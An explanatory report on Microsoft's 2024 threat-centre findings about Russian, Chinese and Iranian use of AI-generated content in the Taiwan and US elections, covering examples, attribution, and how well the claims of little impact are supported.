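# Microsoft's 2024 reports on AI-generated content in foreign election interference

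## Microsoft's threat centre and its 2024 election reports

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) is a team inside Microsoft that tracks influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts by a state or its proxies to shape opinion in another country. Between November 2023 and October 2024, MTAC published a series of reports on what Russia, China and Iran were doing around Taiwan's election of January 2024 and the US presidential election that November. The reports paid special attention to generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. MTAC found that nearly every group it followed had tried AI, mostly with little effect. That finding applies to the tools of 2024. Shortly before the US midterms of November 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that the same states had been using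 chatbots to plan whole campaigns.

### The team and what it can see

MTAC grew out of Miburo, a small company that specialised in detecting foreign information operations and worked in 16 languages. Microsoft (2022) announced in June 2022 that it was buying the firm, and completed the purchase on 1 July. Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, joined Microsoft as part of the deal. He was a former US Army officer and FBI agent who had served on the bureau's Joint Terrorism Task Force, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft to acquire cyber threat analysis startup Miburo*. By 2024 Watts was general manager of MTAC, and Microsoft announced its April report on East Asia under his name.

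The Miburo analysts joined Microsoft's Customer Security and Trust division, where they were to work alongside the people who follow state hackers. In *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, the MTAC analyst Nick Monaco said the team was part of Microsoft Threat Intelligence. In *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, his written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Microsoft's president put the team's staff in the "dozens" (Smith, 2024).

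Microsoft said it bought Miburo because states combine propaganda with cyberattacks, so a company that defends its customers against the attacks needs to understand the propaganda too. Those customers include political campaigns and election offices. There was also a business reason, since GeekWire expected the deal to boost Microsoft's growing cybersecurity business. By 2024 Smith was also arguing that a company "heavily invested in AI" had a responsibility to counter its misuse. Microsoft was therefore reporting on the abuse of a technology that it sold. It is unclear how its commercial interests might affect its findings, because reporting little harm could help it sell AI, while reporting grave danger could help it sell security.

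MTAC has different sources for hacking and for influence operations. For hacking, Microsoft has data from its own products, which it has put at 84 trillion threat signals a day. Influence operations mostly run on other companies' services, such as X, Telegram and YouTube, where the analysts appear to rely largely on publicly available posts, channels, websites and view counts. Monaco said that MTAC followed one Chinese network in 58 languages across more than 180 platforms and websites. For Taiwan's election, the team also drew on the work of local groups, including the Taiwan FactCheck Center and Doublethink Lab.

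Microsoft's AI for Good Lab built models to detect AI-generated media and trained them on about 200,000 real and AI-generated examples. Smith described models for images and video but did not mention any for audio. By April 2024, MTAC also had a procedure by which its analysts and three other Microsoft teams identified, triaged and logged cases of states using generative AI in their campaigns.

### The fear of 2024 and the Tech Accord

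Generative tools had become widely available in late 2022, and 2024 was an unusually full election year. *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) said that more than two billion people would have a chance to vote in nationwide elections over 14 months, and warned of "unprecedented challenges". Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) describes an expectation many people held, that polished synthetic videos would deceive or confuse the public on a mass scale and perhaps change the outcome of an election.

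MTAC's own first forecast, *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), was more restrained, with one paragraph on generative AI in five pages. MTAC wrote that since July 2023 Russia-affiliated actors had been publishing increasingly sophisticated videos that imitated real news coverage, and it expected the videos to improve as the technology did. A longer passage gives reasons unrelated to AI why the stakes were high, chiefly the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the tension over Taiwan. Five months later MTAC called malicious generative AI the "dominant conversation" across the 2024 elections.

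The technology industry responded jointly with the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Microsoft signed it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, together with what Smith described as twenty-seven of the world's largest technology companies. The accord's eight commitments fall under three headings: making deepfakes harder to create, detecting and responding to them, and promoting transparency and public resilience.

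Under the first heading, Microsoft attached "content credentials", a machine-readable record of origin, to images from its main consumer image generators. Under the second, it opened a website where candidates could report deceptive AI content on its consumer services. Under the third, it held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries. MTAC's reports belong under the second heading. In April 2024 Microsoft wrote that the team's work would support its commitment to detect and respond to deceptive deepfakes. It cited the accord again in August, and the reports were partly its account of how it was meeting that commitment.

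### Terms

AI-generated content is text, image, audio or video made entirely or almost entirely by a generative model. AI-enhanced content is authentic material that someone has altered or supplemented with AI, for instance by laying a synthetic voice over real footage. Microsoft's report on East Asia, *Same targets, new playbooks*, uses the label "AI content" for both. A deepfake is AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. It may be entirely synthetic, or only its soundtrack may be false.

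Many fakes are made without a generative model. A simple forgery might be a false story under a copied news logo, or a deceptive edit of a genuine clip. In a staged video, a hired or fake witness acts out a false story. An actor is the group behind a set of operations. Actors publish much of their material through sockpuppets, which are accounts that pose as ordinary people.

Whether an operation succeeded also depends on the measure used. Reach is the number of times content appeared on screens or was viewed. Engagement means likes, replies and shares, which may come from real users or from the actor's own accounts. Deception occurs when viewers believe false content, and a clip can get a million views without deceiving anyone. An electoral effect is a change in whether or how people vote. MTAC did not measure electoral effects in any of its reports.

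MTAC also borrowed the distinction between election influence and election interference from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Election influence is any overt or covert foreign effort to affect an election, including voters' preferences. Election interference is influence that targets the technical side of an election, such as voter registration.

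### The documents

Five of the documents form a numbered series on the US election. Microsoft published the first two in November 2023 and April 2024. It followed them with *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) in August, *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) in September and *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) in October. The East Asia report and a June report on the Paris Olympics are not part of the series. All of the election reports are between five and nine pages long and also cover hacking.

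Microsoft announced the reports in blog posts, usually under a different title and in two cases a day before the date on the report, so the same report can appear under two titles and two dates. The wording can also differ. In *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, the announcement of the East Asia report, Microsoft wrote that there was "little evidence" that the Chinese efforts had swayed opinion. The heading in the report itself is more definite, "AI surges (but fails to sway)".

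| Date | Document | Subject | Main statement about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 November 2023 | First election report | Russia, Iran and China a year before the US vote | Russian actors would probably use generative AI, and improve at it |
| 4 April 2024 | East Asia report | China and North Korea, including Taiwan's election | First time Microsoft had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election |
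| 17 April 2024 | Second election report | Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity early in the US campaign | Deepfake videos had not caused mass deception; simple forgeries drew several times more views and shares |
| June 2024 | Paris Olympics report | Russian operations against the Games | A Russian actor used generative AI repeatedly "to little effect", as Microsoft summed it up in August |
| 9 August 2024 | Third election report | Iran's entry into the US campaign | Nearly all actors had tried AI content, and many had gone back to older techniques |
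| 17 September 2024 | Fourth election report | Russia's turn against Kamala Harris | One Russian actor was using AI to produce more than its staff could alone |
| 23 October 2024 | Fifth election report | The last two weeks before the US vote | Older techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content |

### Code names

Microsoft names the groups it follows after weather. According to its naming guide, Microsoft reserves "Flood" for influence operations and puts a distinguishing word before it. A group still under study is called "Storm" with a four-digit number until Microsoft reaches "high confidence" about its origin or identity. Monaco said on the podcast that a group moves from Storm to Flood when analysts have enough data under the diamond model, a standard security framework that describes an operation by its adversary, infrastructure, capabilities and victims.

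Microsoft replaced several groups' Storm numbers with names in the middle of the election year, which makes the reports awkward to read in sequence. The group called Storm-1376 in both April reports is Taizi Flood by August. Storm-1099 became Ruza Flood over the same months, and Storm-1841, which first appeared in the election series in August, was Volga Flood by September. Other researchers use different names for the same groups. The security company Mandiant, for example, calls the network most people know as Spamouflage "Dragonbridge".

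| First name in the reports | Later Microsoft name | Name elsewhere | Country | Typical activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-1376 | Taizi Flood | Spamouflage, Dragonbridge | China | Mass posting in dozens of languages through large numbers of accounts |
| Storm-1099 | Ruza Flood | Doppelganger | Russia | Forged copies of news outlets, and invented outlets of its own |
| Storm-1841 | Volga Flood | Rybar | Russia | Military blogging under a public brand, with covert channels for US audiences |
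| Storm-1516 | none in 2024 | none given | Russia | Staged videos with false witnesses |
| Storm-1679 | none in 2024 | none given | Russia | Videos that imitate news outlets and intelligence agencies |
| Storm-1852 | none in 2024 | none given | China | Sockpuppets posing as US voters, with short political videos |
| Storm-2035 | none in 2024 | none given | Iran | Websites posing as US news outlets |

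Microsoft could attribute a group to a country while still using a temporary Storm number for it. It lists Storm-1516 and Storm-1679 under Russia and Storm-2035 under Iran, although all three kept their temporary labels through the election. The guide lists Storm-1852 only as a group in development, but MTAC tied it to China in the election reports and, in August, more narrowly to the Chinese Communist Party.

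### Attribution

Attributing a video to a state means judging that it came from a certain actor and that the actor works for that state. MTAC relied heavily on actors' habits to make the first judgement. A typical Storm-1516 story starts with a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist on a video channel created only for that purpose. Websites that look independent then pick up the story, Russian officials and sympathisers repeat it, and after days or weeks Americans share it, probably unaware of where it began. When a new video follows that route and passes through a website used in earlier operations, there is a fairly strong case that it came from the same actor. MTAC's analysts also read the source code of Storm-2035's web pages and found signs of AI tools that reword stolen articles.

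The link to a government is harder to show from outside. MTAC's best-documented case in these reports is probably Ruza Flood. Microsoft traced two of its outlets to employees of ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation, who had created them within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In September 2024 the US Justice Department separately disclosed Dialog's role and backing from Russia's Presidential Administration. MTAC's wording is looser elsewhere. In April it described Taizi Flood as "linked" to the Chinese Communist Party, and in October it named the Ministry of Public Security. "Linked" and "affiliated" don't specify whether the state directs, funds or only approves of an operation.

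MTAC also graded some of its judgements in phrases common in US intelligence work, though none of the five election reports defines them. Intelligence agencies use "confidence" to rate the evidence for a claim, and words like "likely" and "almost certainly" to rate the probability that it is true. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but too thin or too poorly corroborated for high confidence. MTAC wrote that the teams running Ruza Flood's outlets "almost certainly" worked at Dialog's direction. It had only moderate confidence that the Chinese Communist Party ran a set of sockpuppets posing as Americans. In October 2024, it also had moderate confidence that Storm-1516 was responsible for a video accusing Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault.

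MTAC stated most of its attributions outright, without a confidence level and usually with little of the underlying evidence, so a reader has to take them partly on trust. By Microsoft's account, ODNI confirmed MTAC's attribution of one staged video about Harris, and a State Department notice on Rybar cited accounts that MTAC had exposed in August. This agreement gives the attributions some outside support, but Smith told the Senate that Microsoft shares data with governments, so the company and the agencies may have been looking at some of the same evidence.

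## What AI content the reports recorded in Taiwan and the United States

Although nearly all the actors MTAC followed had tried AI, its reports describe only a handful of specific examples of AI content aimed at Taiwanese or American audiences. Some imitated a well-known person's voice, others used an AI-generated picture or newsreader, and a group of Iranian websites used AI to reword other people's articles. Few readers would notice that software had reworded a news story, though viewers may notice a bad imitation of a politician.

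### Synthetic voices

Terry Gou, founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, ran for president of Taiwan as an independent and dropped out in November 2023. On election day, 13 January 2024, the Chinese network Storm-1376 (Spamouflage) posted videos in which a voice like Gou's endorsed one of the remaining candidates, though Gou had not formally endorsed anyone. Microsoft said YouTube acted before the videos reached a significant number of users, but gave no view count.

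Microsoft called the voice "likely AI generated, as Gou made no such statement". The absence of such a statement is good evidence that the endorsement was false but weak evidence that AI made it, since a mimic or an edit of old recordings could have produced the same thing. Microsoft may have had other evidence, but it published no forensic analysis of the clips.

Two days before the vote, a letter in Gou's name had spread through social media and messaging apps. Taipei Times (2024) reported that it backed Hou You-yi of the Kuomintang, the same candidate Microsoft said the audio endorsed. The Taiwan FactCheck Center (2024) rated the letter false in *【假借冠名】網傳「台灣阿銘的公開信」?*. Gou's spokesperson told the center that his office had not issued the letter and that lawyers were handling the matter. Someone familiar with Gou's writing thought the style was too literary to be his.

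Microsoft did not mention that John Hsuan, an honorary executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, had told reporters that the letter passed through his hands. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Hsuan said that as an old friend he was putting into words what Gou wanted to say. But Taipei Times reported that Hsuan would not say he had written the letter and had been unable to confirm that Gou had read it. Either way, the letter seems to have come at least partly from inside Taiwan. Microsoft never attributed it to Storm-1376, but it discussed the letter and the audio in the same paragraph, so readers could easily take them for parts of one Chinese operation. It seems more likely that Storm-1376 picked up a story that was already circulating and added the audio.

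Taiwanese fact-checkers documented other synthetic voices. In August 2023 someone anonymously sent newsrooms a 58-second recording in which Ko Wen-je, another presidential candidate, appeared to criticise his rival William Lai (Lai Ching-te) of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). In December a video appeared in which a voice like Lai's called him "immoral Lai" and went through his party's scandals. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) reports that forensic experts examined the December recording for the Taiwan FactCheck Center and concluded that the voice was synthetic. This is a stronger basis than the one Microsoft gave for its assessment of the Gou audio.

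In *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察*, a review of false information in the two presidential elections, 邱, 李 and colleagues (2025) at the same center judged that the two fakes of candidates had limited effect because Ko denied the recording at once and it made no sense for Lai to attack his own party.

Taiwanese viewers had more trouble with a late December clip in which Rob Wittman, a US congressman, appeared to endorse Lai and his running mate. Its maker had dubbed a fake voice over a 2022 television interview about the war in Ukraine. The clip probably began on a private TikTok account and moved to Reddit, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum PTT. Li noted that the lips sometimes failed to match the words, but most people in Taiwan did not know how Wittman normally sounded. In April, MTAC likewise wrote that audiences seem better at spotting fakes of people they know well.

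The Wittman clip is AI-enhanced because its pictures were largely real but its voice was fake. Microsoft wrote in April that such mixtures had convinced audiences better than fully synthetic videos, and were cheaper and simpler to make. It also considered fake audio more effective than fake video. Recordings for training a voice model are often easier to get, fake audio takes less computing power to make, and it has none of the visual oddities that give a fake video away. MTAC's example was fake audio of the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová that circulated during Slovakia's election campaign.

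In mid-September 2024, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a video of Kamala Harris with synthetic audio, in which she seemed to say that Donald Trump would not "even die with dignity". The line referred to the attempts on Trump's life, and MTAC thought the video was meant to stoke anger at Harris. It attributed the video to "Russian influence actors" without saying which group. On 23 September, a correspondent for the Russian state outlet RT posted it on X, where it drew tens of thousands of views. Microsoft described this as "little online engagement", while a staged video about Harris drew millions of impressions in the same weeks.

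By MTAC's April reasoning, putting false sound over an existing image should have helped the Harris video, but imitating someone whom American voters had already watched hundreds of times should have hurt it. The view count also partly reflects the correspondent's following. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether synthetic audio works, and a fake of a local election official, which MTAC considered a bigger risk, might have had a different result.

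### Presenters and pictures

Storm-1376 had been using AI news anchors since at least February 2023, and Microsoft reported that the group was producing more of these videos by the winter. The anchors came from outside technology companies, and the operators used CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner ByteDance. A synthetic anchor replaces a hired presenter and doesn't imitate a real person, so it isn't a deepfake in the sense used here. One anchor appeared in videos in Mandarin and English that blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar.

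The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, documented the largest Taiwanese example in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). According to ASPI, the operation started with a 318-page document, "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", which falsely accused Taiwan's outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Somebody uploaded it to Zenodo, a public repository for research data. From 2 January, accounts linked to Spamouflage flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about it. Between 4 and 10 January, channels linked to the network uploaded at least 490 videos about it to YouTube, which then suspended all of them.

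ASPI found that the operators had edited some videos in CapCut. It also found that at least one appeared to use a photorealistic talking portrait that the US company D-ID offers only to paying subscribers, and that another appeared to come from an app by the Chinese company Mobvoi.

A 318-page book is an unusual thing to spread on social media. Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, said, "Nobody's reading a spammy book that someone spammed into their email." Researchers soon worked out that the book was "a script for generative AI videos", as the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) put it. The synthetic presenters could also cite it. *From Taipei to Brussels* (Ferenczy and Lau, 2025) uses the book as one of its two case studies of the election. Lau leads a team at Doublethink Lab.

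The network's distribution of the videos looks much less impressive. Li described a similar video in which a synthetic woman repeated decade-old rumours that Lai had mistresses. The fact-checkers found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had published their first posts between September and December 2022, and almost none had posted anything else. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau traced some of the sharing to Facebook pages that were run from countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar and shared the videos in local groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs.

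In *【謠言風向球】選舉傳言新招! 用AI生成的政治影音 再用假帳號擴散*, 陳, a reporter at the center, judged that the videos had little influence but thought that the combination of quick AI production and fake accounts deserved attention. ASPI also thought the Chinese operations were unlikely to have had much effect on the integrity of the result, but it mainly credited Taiwan's civil society rather than any weakness in the AI. It also described a separate YouTube network from China, with just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, that used AI voiceovers to argue, among other things, that China was winning the technology war with the United States. Those figures suggest that people will watch videos with synthetic narrators, although the network's subject was not an election and view counts can include automated traffic.

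In December 2023 Storm-1376 also promoted a series of AI-generated memes about Lai. Each counted down the days left to "take the DPP out of power", and some accused Lai of embezzling money from a public infrastructure programme. The text was in simplified characters, which people use in mainland China but not in Taiwan, a mistake about the audience that a better image generator wouldn't have corrected. Microsoft gave no figures for the memes.

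Microsoft credited Storm-1376 with creating content in two of the Taiwanese campaigns it charted and with amplifying several pieces from elsewhere. Some AI fakes about the election may have had no state backing. One video altered a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping to make him seem to invite Taiwan's next president to Shanghai, and 陳 attributed it to internet users.

In the December 2023 article *Seeing is not believing*, the Taiwan FactCheck Center reported that most false pictures and videos about the election still came from ordinary photo editing or from real footage in a false context, rather than from AI. After the vote, a video that required no AI, a compilation of 28 clips supposedly showing rigged counting, passed a million views. 邱 and colleagues reported that the center traced 16 of the clips to particular polling stations and found misunderstandings and counting errors that people had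 corrected on the spot.

When wildfires hit Maui, Hawaii, in August 2023, Storm-1376 posted claims in at least 31 languages that the US government had started the fires with a "weather weapon", and illustrated the claims with AI-generated pictures of burning roads and houses. Chinese sockpuppets posing as US voters also illustrated their posts about drugs, immigration and race, sometimes using generative AI. Many of these accounts on X dated from 2012 or 2013 but took on their current identities only in early 2023, so the operators had probably bought or repurposed them. They often asked followers which candidate they supported, which Microsoft thought might be meant to get engagement, or possibly to learn how Americans think about politics. Two sample posts in the April election report had about 3,000 views each, but Microsoft did not say whether they involved AI.

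The clearest example of AI-generated video came from the Russian group Rybar (Volga Flood). In January and February 2024 it set up accounts on X and Telegram under the name "TEXASvsUSA", which posted inflammatory news about immigration and called for mobilisation and violence. The accounts carried a 30-second video, "Hold the Line", in which a horde of immigrant zombies gathers at the southern US border. Viewers could not have mistaken this animated propaganda for real footage, so it should be judged by how many people watched it and whether it influenced them. Microsoft gave no view count and wrote only that a Russian and a Chinese actor had used generative AI "with limited to no impact". "Hold the Line" is the only Russian AI content that Microsoft described in that report.

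It is harder to tell which Chinese content that sentence refers to. The August report covers two Chinese actors, and Microsoft did not clearly identify any of their material as AI content. Taizi Flood (Storm-1376) had used hundreds of accounts to imitate students at pro-Palestinian protests, in part by copying text from real accounts. Storm-1852 had made short videos mocking President Biden, some of which drew hundreds of thousands of views. In September Microsoft described some of that group's videos as edits of news footage, again without mentioning AI. Microsoft more likely meant Taizi Flood, since in April MTAC had called it one of the most prolific users of AI content. But if Microsoft meant Storm-1852, some of the AI content it dismissed had reached more people than the Harris deepfake did. Readers can't check Microsoft's finding of little impact without knowing which content it meant.

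### Text, and AI as labour

The Iranian network Storm-2035 tried to hide its use of AI from readers. Its four fake US news sites targeted both liberals and conservatives. Nio Thinker catered to liberals with long, sarcastic articles that called Trump an "opioid-pilled elephant in the MAGA china shop". Savannah Time offered conservative news, supposedly from the city of Savannah. A third site, EvenPolitics, had been running since at least 2022. All four belonged to a group of more than a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic.

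MTAC judged that the operators probably used AI tools and search-optimisation plugins to write headlines and keywords and to reword the stolen US articles. The rewording hid where an article had come from, and the keywords helped to draw visitors from search engines. These articles are hard to classify as either AI-generated or AI-enhanced, because software may have produced most of the wording while human journalists did the original reporting.

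In August, Microsoft had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media. A week later, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to the same operation. Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) described the operation as the first focused on the US elections that OpenAI had found and removed, although the operators wrote at least as much about Gaza and the Olympics.

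OpenAI had used Microsoft's report as a lead, so its findings are not fully independent. But it could see what the operators had asked ChatGPT to do, which MTAC had to infer from the finished web pages. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites, including the three that Microsoft had named. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives. The operators produced some comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other users' posts. They also posted about fashion and beauty, perhaps to look like ordinary people.

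Most of the social media posts that OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. It placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. At that level, an operation is active on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared its content. The operators seem to have thought their work was more successful. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that one of them asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations were more effective than Russia's or China's. OpenAI did not find that article online.

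In the same report, OpenAI said that operators of such campaigns usually turned to its models after setting up their accounts and email addresses but before publishing anything. They used AI at that stage to write or translate, and the audience saw only the result. The Gou audio was different because it depended on listeners believing that the synthetic voice was real.

Engagement figures are a poor measure of how much work AI saves. If an operator can use it to produce a week's articles in an afternoon, it saves the same amount of time whether ten people read them or ten thousand. None of the MTAC reports estimates these savings. The closest is Microsoft's remark in September that Volga Flood was using AI to produce more than its staff could alone. That staff already included people with skills in regional analysis, illustration, mapping and foreign languages. Microsoft gave no example of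 the extra output and did not indicate how much there was.

The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab expected generative AI to make Chinese manipulation cheaper and more plentiful, Taiwan News reported. The Taiwan FactCheck Center tried readily available software and found that a user could make an AI film of decent quality in under half an hour, according to Li.

Despite the savings from AI, Storm-2035 did not publish at high volume. In October 2024, two months after its exposure, Microsoft found each of the operation's sites still publishing about eight articles a week, which a few human writers could have managed. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the operators also returned to ChatGPT and were banned again. They had been writing prompts in Persian and generating tweets about a dozen at a time for accounts that posed as residents of the US, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. A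 typical tweet had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, but the tweets took so little effort to make that the operators had little reason to stop.

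## What "little impact" means and how well the evidence supports it

Microsoft never defined "impact" in its election reports. Some of its statements are about reach, others about engagement or deception. An operation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a forged voice message to a single election official reaches almost no one, but it could do real damage if the official acts on it.

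The statements below come from the East Asia report and from what Microsoft wrote in its election reports of April, August and October 2024.

| Date | Statement | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | "Little evidence" that Chinese efforts had swayed opinion | Opinion, which is none of the four measures exactly |
| April | States' AI content had rarely achieved much reach on social media | Reach |
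| April | Only a few cases of "genuine audience deception" | Deception |
| April | Fake stories under copied news logos got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video | Reach and engagement |
| August | A Russian and a Chinese actor had used AI "with limited to no impact" | Unclear |
| October | The Harris deepfake got "little online engagement" | Engagement, though the only figure was for views |
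| October | Older techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content | Reach, and something unspecified |

Microsoft did not claim to know the effect on the election. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, went further. Its *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024) opens by stating that America's adversaries did not significantly affect the results. A few lines later, FDD grants that impact is hard to assess, since even viral content may leave a viewer unmoved. It offered no measurement of votes.

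### The argument and the comparison cases

By April, MTAC's analysts had recorded cases of states using generative AI, but few had spread widely and even fewer had deceived anyone. Meanwhile, audiences were sharing the kind of forgery that influence actors had been making for a decade. MTAC concluded that AI had added little so far, and expected the simplest manipulations to have the most impact in November as well.

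The best figures for the older techniques date from after Russian actors began targeting Kamala Harris. In late August and early September, Storm-1516 released two staged videos. One showed supposed Harris supporters attacking a person whom the accounts sharing it called a Trump rally attendee, and Microsoft reported that it received millions of views. In the other, a performer claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run in 2011. Storm-1516 spread that story through a website it had set up days earlier to pose as a San Francisco news outlet, and the video drew millions of impressions. Storm-1679 posted a video of a fake New York billboard with false claims about Harris's policies. The video had more than 100,000 views on X within four hours of appearing on Telegram.

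The Harris deepfake drew tens of thousands of views, far fewer than either staged video. The gap between the deepfake and the billboard is less striking and could be small.

In a third Storm-1516 video from September, a man posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft called the video "clearly scripted and unconvincing" and thought the group's strength was in fabricating a superficial trail of evidence for a sensational story. If that is right, realism was not what made these stories spread, so a more realistic picture wouldn't have helped much. This is probably a better reason to expect little from deepfakes than any of the view counts.

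US intelligence agencies came to a similar view. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) said that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. CyberScoop's *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses* quotes the accompanying briefing as calling AI a "malign influence accelerant". But "accelerate" describes production, and operations can produce content faster whether it reaches many people or few.

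ODNI also gave two reasons for low reach that are unrelated to the quality of the fakes. Some of the AI content had barely been released, and some had a purpose other than influencing the election. Russia had made more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video, but had released and spread it to varying degrees. China was using AI to inflame divisive issues such as drugs and abortion, but not in any specific operation aimed at the election's outcome.

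### Where AI content does better

In April, Microsoft listed five conditions under which AI content works better, so it did not argue that such content always fails. Two of them, mixing AI with real material and using audio instead of video, came up in connection with the Wittman clip and the Gou recording. Another was targeting someone the audience doesn't know well.

The remaining two concern the audience's situation. In public, somebody will usually notice an oddity or find the original footage, and MTAC thought crowds were good at this. But a person who hears a recording on a phone call or in a private message has nobody to check it with. People are also easier to fool when frightened, or when news is breaking and the facts are still unclear. MTAC's example was the AI pictures that Chinese accounts posted during the Maui fires.

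The conditions are plausible, but Microsoft published very little evidence for them. It did not show that the Maui pictures deceived anybody. Its only named example of convincing audio, the fake recording from Slovakia, circulated before the September 2023 parliamentary election, which Microsoft wrongly called presidential. Microsoft did not attribute the recording to a state, so it may not belong in a log of state operations. FDD wrote that deepfakes had "arguably" played a significant role in Slovakia, but it did not measure their effect either.

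The conditions also overlap. Microsoft said audio had done well largely because people tend to hear it in private, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from being audio.

Another difficulty for the main finding is that MTAC relied on public posts. If AI content deceives people best in phone calls and direct messages, MTAC was least able to see it where it works best.

### What the log can support

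Analysts can only log AI content they recognise, and bad fakes are easier to recognise than good ones, so a log of detected fakes will tend to make AI fakes look less convincing than they are. FDD acknowledged that researchers may have missed operations sophisticated enough to avoid detection. Officials quoted by CyberScoop said that foreign actors lagged in making material that could fool existing detection tools, but the officials' sample would not have included any material that did.

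A fake that reaches millions of people would be hard to miss, because it would attract fact-checkers, forensic specialists and rival campaigns. That makes the claim about reach safer than the claim about deception. This reasoning applies much less to text, because a competent machine-written comment looks like any other comment.

Microsoft published neither the log nor the rules for compiling it. Readers don't know how many incidents it held, how many views counted as "much reach", or how an analyst decided that an audience had been genuinely deceived. The number of incidents matters because a technique used less often has fewer chances to produce a hit. Suppose, for illustration, that every item has a 1% chance of spreading widely, whatever the technique. With 20 AI items, there is about an 82% chance that none will spread widely (0.99 to the power of 20). With 200 staged videos, there is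 about an 87% chance that at least one will. An observer would probably conclude that staged videos work better than AI, even though each item had the same chance of spreading.

The only clue to the real number came a year later, when AP's *Microsoft* (2025) reported that the company had identified more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries creating fake content with AI, more than double the number for July 2024. That would put July 2024 at roughly a hundred or fewer, if the count used the same method as MTAC's log, which is uncertain. If each item had a 1% chance of becoming a hit, a hundred items would produce no hits about 37% of the time, and three hundred would produce none about 5% of the time. A few months without a hit would therefore start to be decent evidence that AI items each had less than a 1% chance.

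Storm-1516's success rate also looks higher than 1%. VIGINUM, the French state agency that investigates foreign digital interference, documented 77 operations by the group up to 5 March 2025, and several of its videos went viral in the autumn of 2024 alone. The illustration shows what is missing from Microsoft's evidence, but it doesn't show that AI content was as good as a Storm-1516 video.

Why Storm-1516 succeeded is a separate question. Simple forgeries from other Russian groups mostly did badly. FDD found no sign that Doppelganger's election content, which relied on forged copies of news sites, got significant engagement from real users. It said much the same about Storm-1679's social media posts, although that group tricked fact-checking organisations into spreading its stories more than 250 times. An earlier FDD review, *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain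 Traction* (Lesser, 2024), described foreign election operations in general as seemingly ineffective, with or without AI. Lesser asked the US government to publish figures on an operation's reach whenever it exposed one.

Distribution is the most obvious possible explanation. Storm-1516 had its own websites, and staff of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik sometimes helped its stories reach a much larger English-speaking audience. When Storm-1679 moved its videos from Russian-language Telegram channels to X in September 2024, engagement rose, though Microsoft reported no change in how the group made them. Much of the AI content in MTAC's reports, by contrast, came from Spamouflage, which struggles to find an audience for any of its content. Its autumn campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn got "virtually no authentic engagement", and Microsoft did not mention AI when describing it.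 *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI use in Taiwan and India, likewise found that social context was a key limit on whether content resonated or spread.

The Harris deepfake counts against this explanation, because an RT correspondent posted that too. But one deepfake is weak evidence about a threat actor's whole distribution system. A fair test would have the same network spread the same story twice, once with a performer and once with an AI-generated witness, and nobody has run one.

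### DC Weekly and the cost of production

The best evidence on whether AI made operations cheaper to run comes from DC Weekly, a website in Storm-1516's network. The site posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and carried Storm-1516's fabricated stories among thousands of ordinary articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when its operators adopted AI.

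Until September 2023 the operators copied articles from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From 20 September the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes from the model, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats in a negative light. The operators also used AI to score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

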